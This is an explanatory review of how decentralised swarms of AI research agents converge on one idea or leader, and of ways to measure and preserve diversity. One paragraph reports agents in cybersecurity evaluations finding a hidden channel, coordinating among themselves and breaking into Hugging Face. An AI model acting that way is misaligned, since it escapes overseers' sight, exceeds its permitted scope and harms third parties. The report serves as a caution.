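# Preventing one agent from dominating a decentralised multi-agent research system: diversity mechanisms and their failure modes

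## What a research swarm is, and what it means for one agent or idea to dominate it

A research swarm is a group of AI agents that do research in parallel and choose their own next steps, with no central planner assigning tasks. The agents usually read one another's results, so a good idea can spread within hours. But the whole group can also settle on one idea, or on the work of one early leader, before testing the alternatives fairly. Designers try to prevent this with diversity mechanisms, which are rules or design features meant to keep the group pursuing several lines of inquiry. A line of inquiry is a family of related approaches to a problem, such as all methods in which a model trains on labels it produced itself ("self-training").

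### The research loop, and who directs it

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) defines an agent as a language model with tools, running in a loop. In research, the agent repeatedly proposes an experiment, runs it, scores the result, and shares it.

*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such loop in unusual detail. Four copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, each with eight GPUs, worked to turn Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model that had only had its initial training on raw text, into a capable general assistant. Each agent read a shared record and chose a recipe, which specified the data, the training method and the earlier model to start from. Separate software then trained the new model, scored it on six tasks with a test the agents could not alter, and added the score to the shared record. In 104 hours the average score rose from 15.9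 to 67.3, slightly above the 66.5 scored by the assistant version that the model's vendor had released.

Zhou and colleagues write the choice that agent *k* makes at step *t* as

r_t^(k) ~ π_k( · | H_{t−1})

Each agent *k* draws a recipe *r* from its own tendencies π_k, given the shared history *H* of everything the group has tried. If the agents are copies of one model, they have nearly the same π, and if they also read the same record, they have the same *H*. Four agents are then drawing from nearly the same distribution, and their recipes differ only because of chance and their private notes.

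A swarm is one of several ways to organise such agents. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) contrasts it with a pipeline, which fixes a sequence of stages for one project, and with a planner, an agent that decides what every other agent does next. As *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes it, Google's AI Co-Scientist has a planner, a Supervisor agent that hands out the work of generating, criticising and ranking hypotheses.

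A planner can order nine agents to try nine different things, but it has to know in advance which questions will be fruitful. Asaria and colleagues argue that in research this knowledge is scattered and mostly doesn't exist yet. Zhou and colleagues report that earlier versions of Athanor, with a central scheduler and an approval step for each experiment, constrained strong agents more than they helped them. But Weidener and colleagues cite an evaluation of 180 agent configurations in which central coordination improved results by up to 80% on work that splits easily into parts, while uncoordinated groups amplified errors more than seventeenfold. Working without a planner therefore has drawbacks, including that nobody is responsible for making sure the agents try different things.

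Gusev and Bernal Neira use "swarm" more loosely, for any large group of agents. Their examples include the roughly ten thousand agents that OpenAI ran for 88 hours on a single problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. If thousands of agents repeat one another, they waste a lot of compute.

### One agent or one idea

Agent dominance means that one agent, or its descendants, determines what most of the group works on, whether through results, resources, reputation or access rights. Diversity collapse, which some researchers call "entropy collapse", means that the group's work narrows to a few lines of inquiry before the others have had a fair trial. The two often occur together, but either can happen alone. For example, nine identical agents that never communicate might all choose self-training in the first hour, so diversity would collapse completely without any agent dominating.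 Alternatively, one agent might assign a different method to each of eight others. The work would then be as varied as nine agents could make it, but the choice of methods would depend entirely on one agent's judgement.

The Athanor campaign came close to the leaderless case. Within the first hour, all four agents chose the same public collection of worked reasoning examples as their main training data, and it made up 76–87% of the public data in each agent's first mixture. The agents looked at 43 of the 447 datasets in the pool and used 27. But no single agent dominated the outcome, since 28 of the 32 models that the team evaluated after hour 84 contained training by all four agents.

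A leader can also emerge in a group whose designers never appointed one. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations found a hidden channel, turned it into a message board and used it to coordinate a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Asaria and colleagues note that within days one agent had become a key assigner of tasks. This was an attack, not research, but it suggests that a swarm that starts without a planner may have one a week later.

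To detect agent dominance, an observer needs a record of whose earlier result each experiment started from. This record can mislead, because it can link two experiments even when no ideas passed between them. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) includes a control run in which the software recorded a parent for each experiment, although the agents saw nothing of earlier trials except the current best score.

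### Why groups converge

Agents sometimes converge without any contact because of a shared prior, the tendency of agents built on the same or similar models to make the same choices. Asaria and colleagues cite an experiment by Si, Yang and Hashimoto in which language models generated 4,000 research ideas, of which only about 5% were not duplicates.

Using different language models only partly closes the gap in diversity between AI-generated ideas and human research. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compares AI-generated ideas with human papers from the same research areas, on a scale where higher numbers mean a wider spread. The AI ideas averaged 0.554 and the human papers 0.599. This gap of 7.5% is modest, but it appeared in eleven of twelve scientific fields, with mathematics the exception. The figure was 0.570 between ideas from different language models.

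A shared prior does not determine the exact outcome, though. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) compared independent runs with the same model, task and starting point. Each run tended to stay in its own small region of similar solutions, which they call an "idea basin", and the runs levelled off at very different scores. Some early chance difference must have led them to different basins, and each then stayed in its own even though it had no other run to follow. In Athanor, the cause of the agents' early agreement is harder to identify because they could read each other's files from the start. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to the shared prior, which fits how quickly it appeared, but they did not test this by running the campaign without sharing.

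In herding, by contrast, agents drop their own direction because they see others succeed or agree. The most careful evidence for this comes from *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment on people, to test populations of agents from each of 13 language models. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and recommended any it liked. For each model, one population of 1,440 agents chose with no knowledge of the others, which gave a baseline for each song's intrinsic appeal. Eight more populations, of 720 agents each, saw how many recommendations each song had so far. Another eight saw the counts and also got the list sorted by them.

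Seeing the counts moved every model's choices away from its own baseline. In all 13 models, when the list was sorted, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than the song's intrinsic appeal did. As choices accumulated, popularity drifted back towards intrinsic appeal in 15 of the 16 human populations, but the average drift among the language models with sorted lists was close to zero.

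It is hard to say how much of this carries over to research. Choosing a song has no right answer, but a research agent usually sees a measured score, and following a good score can be sensible. More capable models also herded less. Under the sorted list, the correlation between a model's general capability index score and its departure from the baseline was −0.85. But lower susceptibility did not guarantee self-correction. The comparison with humans is also rough, because people in the original study listened to real recordings and could sample as many as they liked.

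One agent can dominate others that never defer to it if early success brings it more resources or attention, which then bring further success regardless of merit. This is called cumulative advantage, or the Matthew effect. For example, if a scheduler hands out GPU time in proportion to past scores, an agent with a slow-starting idea may still believe in it but have no GPU time to test it. Hashemi and colleagues' sorted list works a little like such a scheduler because it gives the leading songs the best positions. In 12 of the 13 models, the list pushed choices further from the baseline than the counts alone did. Populations that began identically also ended with quite different market shares (a song's fraction of all recommendations), so a good part of success was luck. Asaria and colleagues expect cumulative advantage among research agents as soon as reputation affects funding.

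The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Using different models or starting instructions might help with a shared prior. Hiding results does not, because the agents never needed to see each other's results to agree. Herding calls for limiting or delaying what agents see of one another. Cumulative advantage calls for changing how the system hands out resources, such as by giving each line of inquiry a minimum budget.

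Reruns can help distinguish the causes. If the agents still converge when they work in isolation, the likely cause is a shared prior or a problem with one obviously good answer. If they share results and each rerun settles on a different idea, early accidents are deciding the outcome, which points to herding or cumulative advantage. Reruns cost money, though. The Athanor campaign cost about $12,000, and Zhou and colleagues ran it once.

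### When convergence is right

The underlying trade-off is between exploration (trying uncertain options to learn about them) and exploitation (using the option that looks best so far). Asaria and colleagues cite the organisation theorist James March's 1991 observation that organisations drift towards exploiting what they already know.

A made-up example shows why that drift hurts a group's results. A group has ten experiments left and two methods to choose from. Method A is familiar and adds 1 point per run. Method B is untried. There is a one-in-four chance that it adds 3 points on every run; otherwise it always adds nothing. A run of B is therefore worth 0.75 points on average, so an agent that cares only about its next result picks A every time, and the group finishes with 10 points. If the group instead tries B once and then sticks with whichever method is better, it has a one-in-four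 chance of finishing with 30 points. Otherwise it gets nothing from the first run and 9 points from A. The average is 14.25 points.

The value of testing B depends on how many runs remain. If only one is left, A is the right choice. In a swarm, the agent that tests B risks a lower score, while every agent benefits from the answer. If each agent considers only its own next score, none of them will test B.

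The same arithmetic shows when a group should converge. Once B has failed a decisive test, every further run of it loses a point, and a rule that keeps some agents on B for variety wastes compute. But real tests are rarely decisive. A bug or a badly chosen setting can make a good method fail its first test, and a new method competes against one that the group has already spent days tuning. This makes "a fair trial" the difficult part of the definition of diversity collapse.

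Athanor illustrates the difficulty. At hour 36 one agent noticed that all of the team's fine-tuned models came from the same data collection, so it trained a new line of models on other data. The new line stayed near 55 points, while the team's best model scored near 62. Merging the two lowered the score on logic puzzles, and the agent dropped the new line. A second alternative, trained on shorter examples, also scored lower and was dropped. The team seems to have converged because of this evidence, and its final result did edge past the vendor's own model. But each alternative got only one round of experiments, compared with a day and a half of work on the main line, and no agent compared two data sources under otherwise identical conditions. The team reached 60 points within the first day and gained only about seven more in the following three. Other data might have raised that ceiling,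 but the record doesn't contain enough evidence to tell.

### Measuring how spread out a group is

The usual measure is Shannon entropy. Sort the agents into lines of inquiry, let pᵢ be the share of agents in line *i*, and compute

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The result, measured in bits, is zero when all agents pursue the same line of research. For nine agents, its maximum is log₂ 9 = 3.17, when each pursues a different line. Suppose six agents work on self-training, two on filtering the data and one on combining several models. The shares are 0.667, 0.222 and 0.111. The corresponding terms are 0.39, 0.48 and 0.35, which add up to an entropy of about 1.22 bits.

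An entropy of H bits is easier to interpret as an effective number, 2^H, which is the number of equally popular lines that would give the same entropy. Here 2^1.22 is about 2.3, so the group's three lines are as diverse as about 2.3 equally popular ones.

A cruder measure is the share held by the largest line, here six of nine agents, or 67%. It is easy to read and useful for raising an alarm, but it ignores how the other agents are divided. The largest share is 67% whether the other three agents pursue one idea or three separate ideas, while the effective number rises from 1.9 in the first case to 2.7 in the second.

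Entropy also depends on the period over which it is measured. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, compute it across all agents active at a given moment, after the language model Claude has sorted their ideas into eleven families. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, compute it over a sliding window of 41 proposed methods from a run. If all the agents moved together from one method to the next, entropy would be zero at every moment but high over a long enough window.

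Diversity can recover after it falls. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026), two agents shared a leaderboard, and entropy fell from about 2.8 to 0.8 as both moved to the same winning component. It then rose to about 3.8 after a rule reserving part of the budget for variety made them spread out again. Anyone who measured entropy only at the low point could have mistaken the drop for a permanent collapse.

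The maximum possible entropy depends on the number of available categories. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used between seven and ten method families depending on the problem, so they divide each entropy by its maximum, the log₂ of that number, to get an "evenness" between 0 and 1. The 1.22 bits of the nine-agent example would be an evenness of 0.44 with seven families and 0.37 with ten. In their ten runs, the best score reached about 0.8 of its final value in the first quarter of the run. Their conclusion that the exploratory phase is the productive one seems too strong, because evenness stayed near 0.5 throughout, falling only slightly, and early gains come more easily in almost any search.

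All of these measures treat two versions of self-training as identical and any two families as wholly unrelated. The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, introduced, replaces the categories with degrees of similarity. Give every pair of items a similarity, usually between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (identical), and put the values for *n* items into an *n*-by-*n* table *K*. The eigenvalues λᵢ of *K*/*n* are never negative and add up to one, provided the similarity function meets a standard mathematical condition (positive semidefiniteness), so they can stand in for the shares:

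Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The score runs from 1, when all items are identical, to *n*, when no two have anything in common. For two items with similarity *s*, the eigenvalues are (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2, so two proposals with similarity 0.5 count as 1.75 proposals. If similarity is 1 within a family and 0 between families, the score reduces to the ordinary effective number. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) works out this link in general. The nine agents again score 2.3, but if the three families have similarity 0.5 to one another, the score drops to just under 2.

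In practice, the similarities often come from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 10,000 research proposals, found that the Vendi score agreed with expert judges in 87% of comparisons about which set was more diverse. This supports using the score to compare the diversity of written proposals. The score doesn't measure whether the ideas are good, so nine agents working on nine dissimilar but hopeless ideas would get the maximum of 9. Friedman and Dieng recommend pairing it with a measure of quality.

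Someone also has to choose the similarity function, just as someone has to choose the categories. In Friedman and Dieng's illustration of their score, a red circle and a red square count as one item if judged by colour alone, two if judged by shape alone, and 1.75 if judged by both equally. Likewise, if an observer splits the six self-training agents among the nine into three pairs, according to how they select training examples, the effective number rises from 2.3 to 4.9, although no agent has changed what it is doing.

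The names agents give their methods are a poor guide to whether they are pursuing different ideas. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark built on real AI research problems, agents gave their methods for one task names such as MADER, ASC, DMFCA and CORA, but every method centred on the same technique, entropy minimisation.

The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of categories. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), on website design with AI coding tools, reports the effective number of designs among 73 sites. A version of the Vendi score that gives extra weight to common designs yields 12.0, and as much as 16.3 when only the top part of each page is compared. Sorting the sites into six types, and counting each site that fits none of them as its own type, yields 8.0 by Shannon entropy and 6.0 by another standard index.

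## A proposal for swarms of virtual laboratories, and its pull toward the leader

Braga-Neto (2026), in *The AI Scientific Community*, proposes building a research swarm out of whole virtual laboratories instead of single agents. Each lab has agents that plan, agents that produce hypotheses, code and papers, and agents that anonymously review other labs' work. The labs coordinate through a shared public registry of each lab's claims, the evidence for them and the lab's current level of trust among its peers.

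Reviewing agents vote for the labs whose work they rate highly, and these votes act as citations. Successful labs grow, while unsuccessful ones shrink and may disappear. Braga-Neto suggests votes as a measure of success because many practical problems have no known correct answer to compare results with. The note acknowledges that voting may lead labs to reinforce one another's errors.

Each lab's planner also has an exploration rate, the probability that it tries something new instead of moving towards what has worked elsewhere. The rate can start high and fall over time, so the swarm searches widely at first and converges later.

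### How a particle swarm moves

The rule that moves the labs comes from particle swarm optimisation, a search method that Kennedy and Eberhart introduced in *Particle Swarm Optimization* in 1995. A particle is one candidate solution, and its position *x* is the list of numbers that describes it. The method repeats four steps:

1. Score every particle at its current position.
2. If a particle has just beaten its own record, store the position as its "own best".
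3. Find the best position that any particle in the group has reached, the "group best".
4. Give each particle a new velocity *v*, and add it to the position.

The new velocity is

v_new = w·v + c₁r₁(own best − x) + c₂r₂(group best − x)

The first term keeps the particle moving in its current direction, and *w* sets how strongly. The second pulls it back towards its own best position, and the third pulls it towards the group's best position. The constants c₁ and c₂ set the strength of the two pulls, and r₁ and r₂ are fresh random numbers between 0 and 1. Poli, Kennedy and Blackwell report in *Particle swarm optimization* (2007) that the method often works best if *w* starts around 0.9, which makes particles roam, and falls to around 0.4, which makes them settle.

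In Braga-Neto's version, the labs' positions come from an embedding of the registry's information, and the same three terms move each lab. The note doesn't explain how a lab turns its new position back into a research plan. A point halfway between self-training and data filtering might correspond to a sensible combination of the two, or to no research plan at all.

A small example shows what the third term does. Suppose a single number describes a lab's approach. The lab's own best result came at 10, and the group's best came from another lab, at 4. Set *w* to zero and fix both pulls at 0.5. Wherever the lab is now, its next position is

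x + 0.5(10 − x) + 0.5(4 − x) = 7

The lab settles at 7 and stops searching near 10, even if a peak higher than anything yet found lies at 9.5. It has no evidence that 7 is any good, since 7 is only the midpoint between its own best and the leader's. If 7 scores better than 10, the lab's own best becomes 7, it next moves to 5.5, and it may continue all the way to the leader. Poli and colleagues describe a more general analysis by van den Bergh, which likewise finds that without randomness, and as long as nobody finds anything better, a particle moves toward a weighted average of the two bests, which need not be a peak of any kind.

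Holding the pulls fixed exaggerates the problem, though, because randomness and inertia keep real particles moving. Kennedy imitated their behaviour fairly well on some problems by drawing positions from a bell curve centred midway between the two bests, with a standard deviation equal to the distance between them. In the example, the curve is centred on 7 with a standard deviation of 6, so the lab would still try points near 9.5 now and then. But the search narrows as the lab's own best gets closer to the leader's, so once the lab finds something good near 4, it searches only there.

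### Hiding the leader from most of the group

The standard remedy is to guide each particle using only its neighbours' best positions. In the simplest version, the particles form a ring and each has two neighbours. Researchers call this "local best", and the original arrangement "global best". If neither neighbour of the lab at 10 has found a better result than it has, the lab is not pulled towards 4 and keeps working within reach of the peak at 9.5.

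Blackwell and Kennedy, in *Impact of communication topology in particle swarm optimization*, compared local best and global best on 84 mathematical test problems, with 30 particles and 50 runs of each method per problem. Local best gave significantly better results on 37 problems and global best on 23, with no significant difference on the rest. Global best won 15 to 3 on problems with a single peak, while local best won 34 to 8 on those with several.

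They also built a test with two valleys, one slightly deeper than the other, in which the particles searched for the lowest point. They ran each method 1,000 times on each of seven variants. The global-best swarms never switched from the first valley they reached to the other. Local-best swarms did switch, and when the two valleys were equally steep, they finished in the deeper one in 733 of 1,000 runs, compared with 527 for global-best swarms.

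Engelbrecht (2013), in *Particle Swarm Optimization*, compared local best and global best on 60 problems and concluded that neither was clearly better, even for particular classes of problem. Blackwell and Kennedy reply that Engelbrecht's own counts show the pattern they found, with local best winning 19 times and global best 9 on problems with several peaks. Their reading seems more convincing, and research problems presumably have many peaks.

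The ring's drawback is that discoveries spread slowly, taking up to 15 steps to reach everyone in a ring of 30, compared with one step under global best. This hardly matters for a computer evaluating a formula, but if each round of experiments takes a day, a lab on the far side of the ring could spend two weeks on work that a discovery has already made pointless. In more than half of the problems where global best won, the ring was still improving noticeably in the last quarter of the run, so it often lost because it was slow rather than because it was stuck.

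A compromise may avoid most of this delay. When Blackwell and Kennedy connected each particle to 16 others, information needed only two steps to reach the whole swarm, yet global best now did better on just 12 of the 84 problems and worse on 47. In 1999, Suganthan proposed starting with a ring and widening each neighbourhood until it includes the whole swarm.

Braga-Neto uses neither, and pulls every lab towards the best position in the swarm. The note says the strength of the two pulls should depend on the collective state of the swarm, which could weaken the leader's pull when the labs bunch together, but it gives no rule for doing so.

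### Votes that bring growth

Votes create a second route to dominance, even if no lab copies another. Pólya's urn is a simple model of this. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball, which stand for one vote each for two equally good labs. Each time a ball is drawn at random, it is returned with a new ball of the same colour, so a lab's chance of getting the next vote is proportional to the votes it already has. Something similar could happen if votes brought a lab more agents, who then produced more work for reviewers to vote for.

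Each lab is equally likely to win the first vote, but the winner then has a two-in-three chance of winning the next. The shares fluctuate at first and then settle, because each new vote changes them less than the one before. With this starting point, every final share between 0 and 100% is equally likely, so there is a 50% chance that one of two identical labs ends up with more than three quarters of the votes, and a 20% chance that one gets more than nine tenths. If the first ten votes split eight to two, the leader's expected final share is 75%, however many votes follow. If votes didn't depend on a lab's size, the shares would drift back towards half each.

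Better work corrects this only slowly. Suppose red's work is better, so that each of its votes attracts new votes at a 10% higher rate than each of blue's. Red will eventually pull ahead, but after 1,000 votes blue still leads in about one run in three.

Braga-Neto gives no formula linking votes to growth, so the urn illustrates a risk in the design but doesn't predict its size. Reviewers who judged work only on its quality would weaken the effect. But the registry shows how much the community trusts each lab, and anonymous review doesn't help much if reviewers can guess whose work they are reading.

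### The safeguards, and which causes they reach

The note has no section on the "mechanisms for preventing lab dominance and preserving diversity" listed in its abstract. It predicts that some labs will keep exploring alternatives while the rest move towards "hot" ideas, and it mentions four design choices that might help. Each needs testing against the three causes of convergence: a shared prior, herding and cumulative advantage.

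Varied starting points can counter a shared prior, but somebody has to assign them, since labs built on the same model will probably start in similar places if they choose for themselves. Even assigned starting points only delay herding, because the pull towards the group best acts from the first round. In the two-peak test, the particles started at random positions, yet under global best every swarm stayed on its first peak.

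The exploration rate directly limits herding. With 16 labs, a rate of 30% means about five labs try something new in each round, while a rate of 5% means fewer than one does on average. Lowering the rate makes some sense as the remaining experiments run out, but if it depends only on elapsed time, exploration will be weakest just when the labs have converged, whether or not they have tested the alternatives fairly. The new ideas also come from the same models as the old ones, so a shared prior limits how new they are. A lab that explores an idea that starts slowly will also collect few votes and shrink.

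Pursuing several objectives, such as high accuracy and low compute use, could split the community into what Braga-Neto calls "rival camps". This is perhaps the most promising of the four against herding, because if the most accurate method also needs a lot of computation, no single result is best for everyone to follow. It works only when the objectives conflict, and each camp can still have its own dominant lab. If growth depends on a single vote total, the camp that most reviewers favour will take resources from the others.

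Mixing language models only partly addresses the shared prior, because ideas from different models still vary less than human ones. Braga-Neto suggests using smaller models for routine steps and stronger ones for high-stakes decisions, but this could defeat the purpose, since the same strong model might then choose every lab's direction. Another cost-saving suggestion is for labs to keep their own planners but share the other agents. If the shared agents include the reviewers, a single set of reviewers' tastes would determine which labs grow.

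None of the four does much about cumulative advantage. A cap on growth, a minimum budget for each line of inquiry or a period of protection for new labs would address it, but the note proposes none of these. It also reports no experiment and says only that a working system is under development.

### The working system

That system appeared in July 2026 in *An Agentic AI Scientific Community for Automated Neural Operator Discovery* (Loo and Braga-Neto, 2026). It used 16 virtual labs to design neural operators, which are neural networks that learn to solve whole families of equations, such as those describing fluid flow. Each design is a stack of two to eight blocks, drawn from five kinds. In every lab, a language model proposes a design, ordinary software trains and scores it, and a language model reviews designs from other labs. Highly cited labs start new labs that follow their direction,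 and the new labs replace uncited ones.

The overall score weights accuracy at 0.70, robustness to noise at 0.20, and small size and novelty at 0.05 each. Raising novelty from zero to the maximum therefore adds only as much to the score as raising accuracy by 0.07.

The experiment covered five problems, with three runs of 20 rounds on each. Loo and Braga-Neto then repeated it with simple rules in place of the language models. These rules moved each lab by particle swarm updates and allocated votes in proportion to accuracy, so this version is closer to the movement rule in the original note. On a fluid-flow problem, two of the three rule-based runs ended with a stack made entirely of one kind of block, whereas all 15 winning designs from the language-model runs, across the five problems, mixed several kinds. The two versions were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy on every problem,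 but runs with language models took two to four times longer.

Loo and Braga-Neto's data support a much weaker claim than their conclusion that language models are needed to preserve diversity. Only three of the 15 winning designs from the rule-based version used a single kind of block, and others mixed as many as four. The language models were also instructed to propose something different if the swarm was converging, and to mark down designs identical to the current best. Across 4,817 planning decisions, they chose to "hybridise" 99.8% of the time and never chose to exploit the leading design. Loo and Braga-Neto acknowledge that the prompt partly caused this, but they did not report a run with the same model and without those instructions, which would show how much. All the labs also used the same small model, Gemma 3 12B, so the experiment did not test mixing models.

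A more basic problem with the measurement is that each design can combine many kinds of block without the group pursuing many designs. If all 16 labs proposed the same mixture of Fourier, attention and wavelet blocks, every design would be a hybrid and the group's entropy would be zero. There are hints of this kind of uniformity, since on one problem two of the three runs ended with exactly the same sequence of blocks.

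The voting results are more encouraging. Reviewers' votes had an average rank correlation of 0.64 with measured accuracy, so early luck probably mattered less than it does in the urn. But the reviewers could see each design's measured score, and Braga-Neto had suggested using votes on problems where no such score exists.

It is unknown whether one lab came to dominate, because Loo and Braga-Neto do not report how many of the final labs descended from the most cited one, or how much the 16 labs' proposals differed in each round. They have published every planner's prompts and replies, so a reader could at least measure how much the proposals differed.

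## Models of scientists who learn from one another's results

Particle swarms often did better on problems with several peaks when each particle saw only its neighbours' results. Philosophers of science have asked whether human researchers, too, can share their results too widely. Their models leave out most of what makes research difficult, but they make it possible to calculate when sharing does harm and how much.

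### How shared bad luck ends a line of inquiry

Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, studied a model that the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal had proposed in 1998. Scientists choose between an established method and a new one. Everyone knows how often the established method succeeds. The new one is either slightly better or slightly worse, and nobody knows which. Each round has three steps:

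1. Every scientist uses whichever method currently looks better to them.
2. They see their own results and those of their neighbours in a communication network.
3. They revise their beliefs with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

The simulation stops when everyone is more than 99.99% sure that the new method is better, or when everyone has gone back to the old one. Going back is permanent once everyone has done it, because using the old method produces no evidence about the new one.

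In Zollman's example, four medical researchers put the probability that a new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only the last two test it. The treatment really is better, but both get mildly discouraging results, each with a 40% chance of occurring if the treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. Each result multiplies the odds in the treatment's favour by two-thirds. The most optimistic researcher starts with odds of 0.66 to 0.34, or 1.94. After both results the odds are 0.86, a probability of 0.46, so even this researcher gives up and nobody tests the treatment again. If the optimist had seen only one of the results, the probability would have been about 0.56, and the optimist would have run a second experiment. When the treatment is better, both researchers get such discouraging results 16% of the time.

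Zollman then simulated three kinds of network, with 10,000 runs for each size. In the first, the scientists formed a ring and saw results only from their two neighbours. The second was the same ring, except that everybody could also see one member's results. In the third, everybody saw everybody's results. The plain ring found the better method most often and the fully connected group least often. But the fully connected group was much faster when it succeeded, because accurate results spread through a network as quickly as misleading ones.

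The pattern extended beyond rings. Zollman tried every possible network of three to six scientists, and among those of six, the best predictor of success was the share of possible connections that the network had. The fewer the connections, the more often the group was right. In a fully connected group of six, disappointing results made four times as many scientists switch methods as in the most reliable network of that size. When only one scientist was using the new method, the fully connected group was also almost three times as likely to abandon it in the next round.

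Success in this model was unrelated to whether a few scientists had many more connections than the rest, a result that bears directly on agent dominance. Having one scientist whom everyone hears does some harm, but apparently only because it adds connections, and letting everyone hear everyone is worse. However, the model gives that scientist no extra funding or reputation, so it leaves out cumulative advantage.

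### Why the diversity has to end

A simplified example with made-up numbers shows how separating groups can help a community keep a better method. An old method succeeds 50% of the time and a new one 55%. A group tries the new method ten times and drops it if it succeeds four times or fewer. If the whole community relies on one shared test, it drops the better method about 26% of the time. If three isolated groups each run their own test, all three drop it only about 1.8% of the time.

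The three groups run thirty trials in total instead of ten, but most of the improvement comes from letting each group decide separately, and little comes from the extra data. If the groups pooled all thirty trials and dropped the method when fewer than half succeeded, they would still lose it 23% of the time.

Letting groups decide separately also protects bad methods. If the new method succeeds only 45% of the time, it passes a single test about half the time, but at least one of three isolated groups keeps it 87% of the time. When the new method is better, all three groups keep it in only 40% of cases. In another 58% they disagree, and the groups that dropped it continue using the worse method until someone tells them the new one is better.

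So the groups need to work separately for long enough to test the alternatives, and then share their results. Zollman calls this transient diversity. *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* describes it as a period in which a community explores rival theories in parallel for long enough to identify the best one and converge on it. Sparse networks are one way to produce it. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that habit and noisy communication can also produce it, by slowing the spread of solutions or widening the search.

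Stubbornness can also preserve diversity. In a 2010 model, Zollman gave simulated scientists initial beliefs of varying strength. When those beliefs were very strong, groups did best if everyone saw everyone else's results, because the scientists kept testing their preferred method long enough for good evidence to build up. But stubborn scientists arranged in a ring, where each saw only two neighbours' results, did badly, and many groups still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. Diversity mechanisms that each help a multi-agent system alone may likewise prevent it from ever settling when combined.

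Zollman's historical example is peptic ulcer disease. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer examined stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, saw no bacteria, and concluded that earlier sightings had been contamination. Researchers concentrated on stomach acid, and few seriously investigated bacteria again until the late 1970s. Bacteria were in fact the main cause, and Robin Warren and Barry Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for discovering this. Philosophers have since questioned how much of the delay Palmer's study caused.

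The example also differs from Zollman's model, in which scientists are misled by bad luck. Palmer used a stain that shows these bacteria poorly, so another thousand patients would probably have given the same answer. Separate groups would have helped only if one had picked a different stain, and copies of a single language model might all pick the same one.

### How hard the problem has to be

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O’Connor, 2017) tests the model across a much wider range of settings. Zollman had used success rates of 50% and 50.1% for the two methods, with each scientist making 1,000 attempts per round. With ten scientists, the ring's advantage over full sharing fell below two percentage points once the better method succeeded 51% of the time, and it vanished at 52.5%. The advantage also shrank when scientists made more attempts per round,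 and in large groups. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, the ring was right every time and the fully connected group 99.12% of the time, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds to reach the right answer and the fully connected group took 20.

The important quantity is the gap between the methods' success rates relative to the typical error in one scientist's results. Over 1,000 attempts, an observed success rate typically misses the true one by about 1.6 percentage points. Zollman's gap of 0.1 points is a sixteenth of that error, so one batch of results gives almost no evidence of which method is better. A gap of 2.5 points is about one and a half times the error, and nearly any group will notice it.

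By that standard, many comparisons in a research swarm may be fairly easy. Suppose ten agents compare two training methods whose scores differ by half a point, and rerunning either method typically moves its score by one point. The gap is half the error, which is eight times the ratio in Zollman's setting and close to the region where a sparse network improved reliability by only about two percentage points. Random noise alone seems a weak reason to stop agents from reading each other's results. Bugs and badly chosen settings are a better reason, because repeating a flawed experiment doesn't correct it, but the model doesn't include such errors.

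Rosenstock and colleagues do not entirely reject Zollman's claim that the ranking of the three networks stays the same whatever the settings. They never saw the ranking reverse, and they allow that the effect may persist at a size too small for their simulations to detect. One could also argue in Zollman's defence that communities most need help with hard problems. Rosenstock and colleagues reply that it is strange to hide data because data is scarce. They would rather have scientists keep investigating both theories, or demand more evidence before dropping one, since everybody can then still use all the results.

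In a related model by Kummerfeld and Zollman, compulsory exploration seems to make open sharing work. Each of eight agents usually picks the option with the best average so far, but tries the other one a fixed share of the time. When that share was 5%, agents connected in a ring earned more than a fully connected group. When it was 35%, the fully connected group earned more. As in the original model, both effects faded when the better option became easier to recognise. This is a good argument for combining open results with compulsory exploration, provided the exploration eventually stops.

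### Copying on rugged landscapes

Research rarely involves a choice between only two methods. A training recipe combines many choices, and a change that helps one recipe can ruin another. Modellers represent this as a rugged landscape, where each combination of choices is a location and its quality is the height. An agent that changes one thing at a time and keeps only improvements will stop at a peak that may be much lower than the highest one.

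In 2007 Lazer and Friedman simulated agents that copied their best-performing neighbour, or made small changes of their own when no neighbour was doing better. In the long run, agents who saw only their immediate neighbours found better solutions than agents who saw everyone. However, when Mason and Watts tested people in eight different networks in 2012, the better-connected groups did better and their members explored more.

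Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) offer an explanation in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*. They simulated groups of 100 agents in ten networks, including the eight that Mason and Watts used. Each agent looked at a few others, usually three, and considered either the best solution among them or the most common one. The agent adopted that solution only if it was better than its current one, and otherwise tried changing one element of its own. Groups did better in sparse networks when agents considered the best solution, and in dense networks when they considered the most common one.

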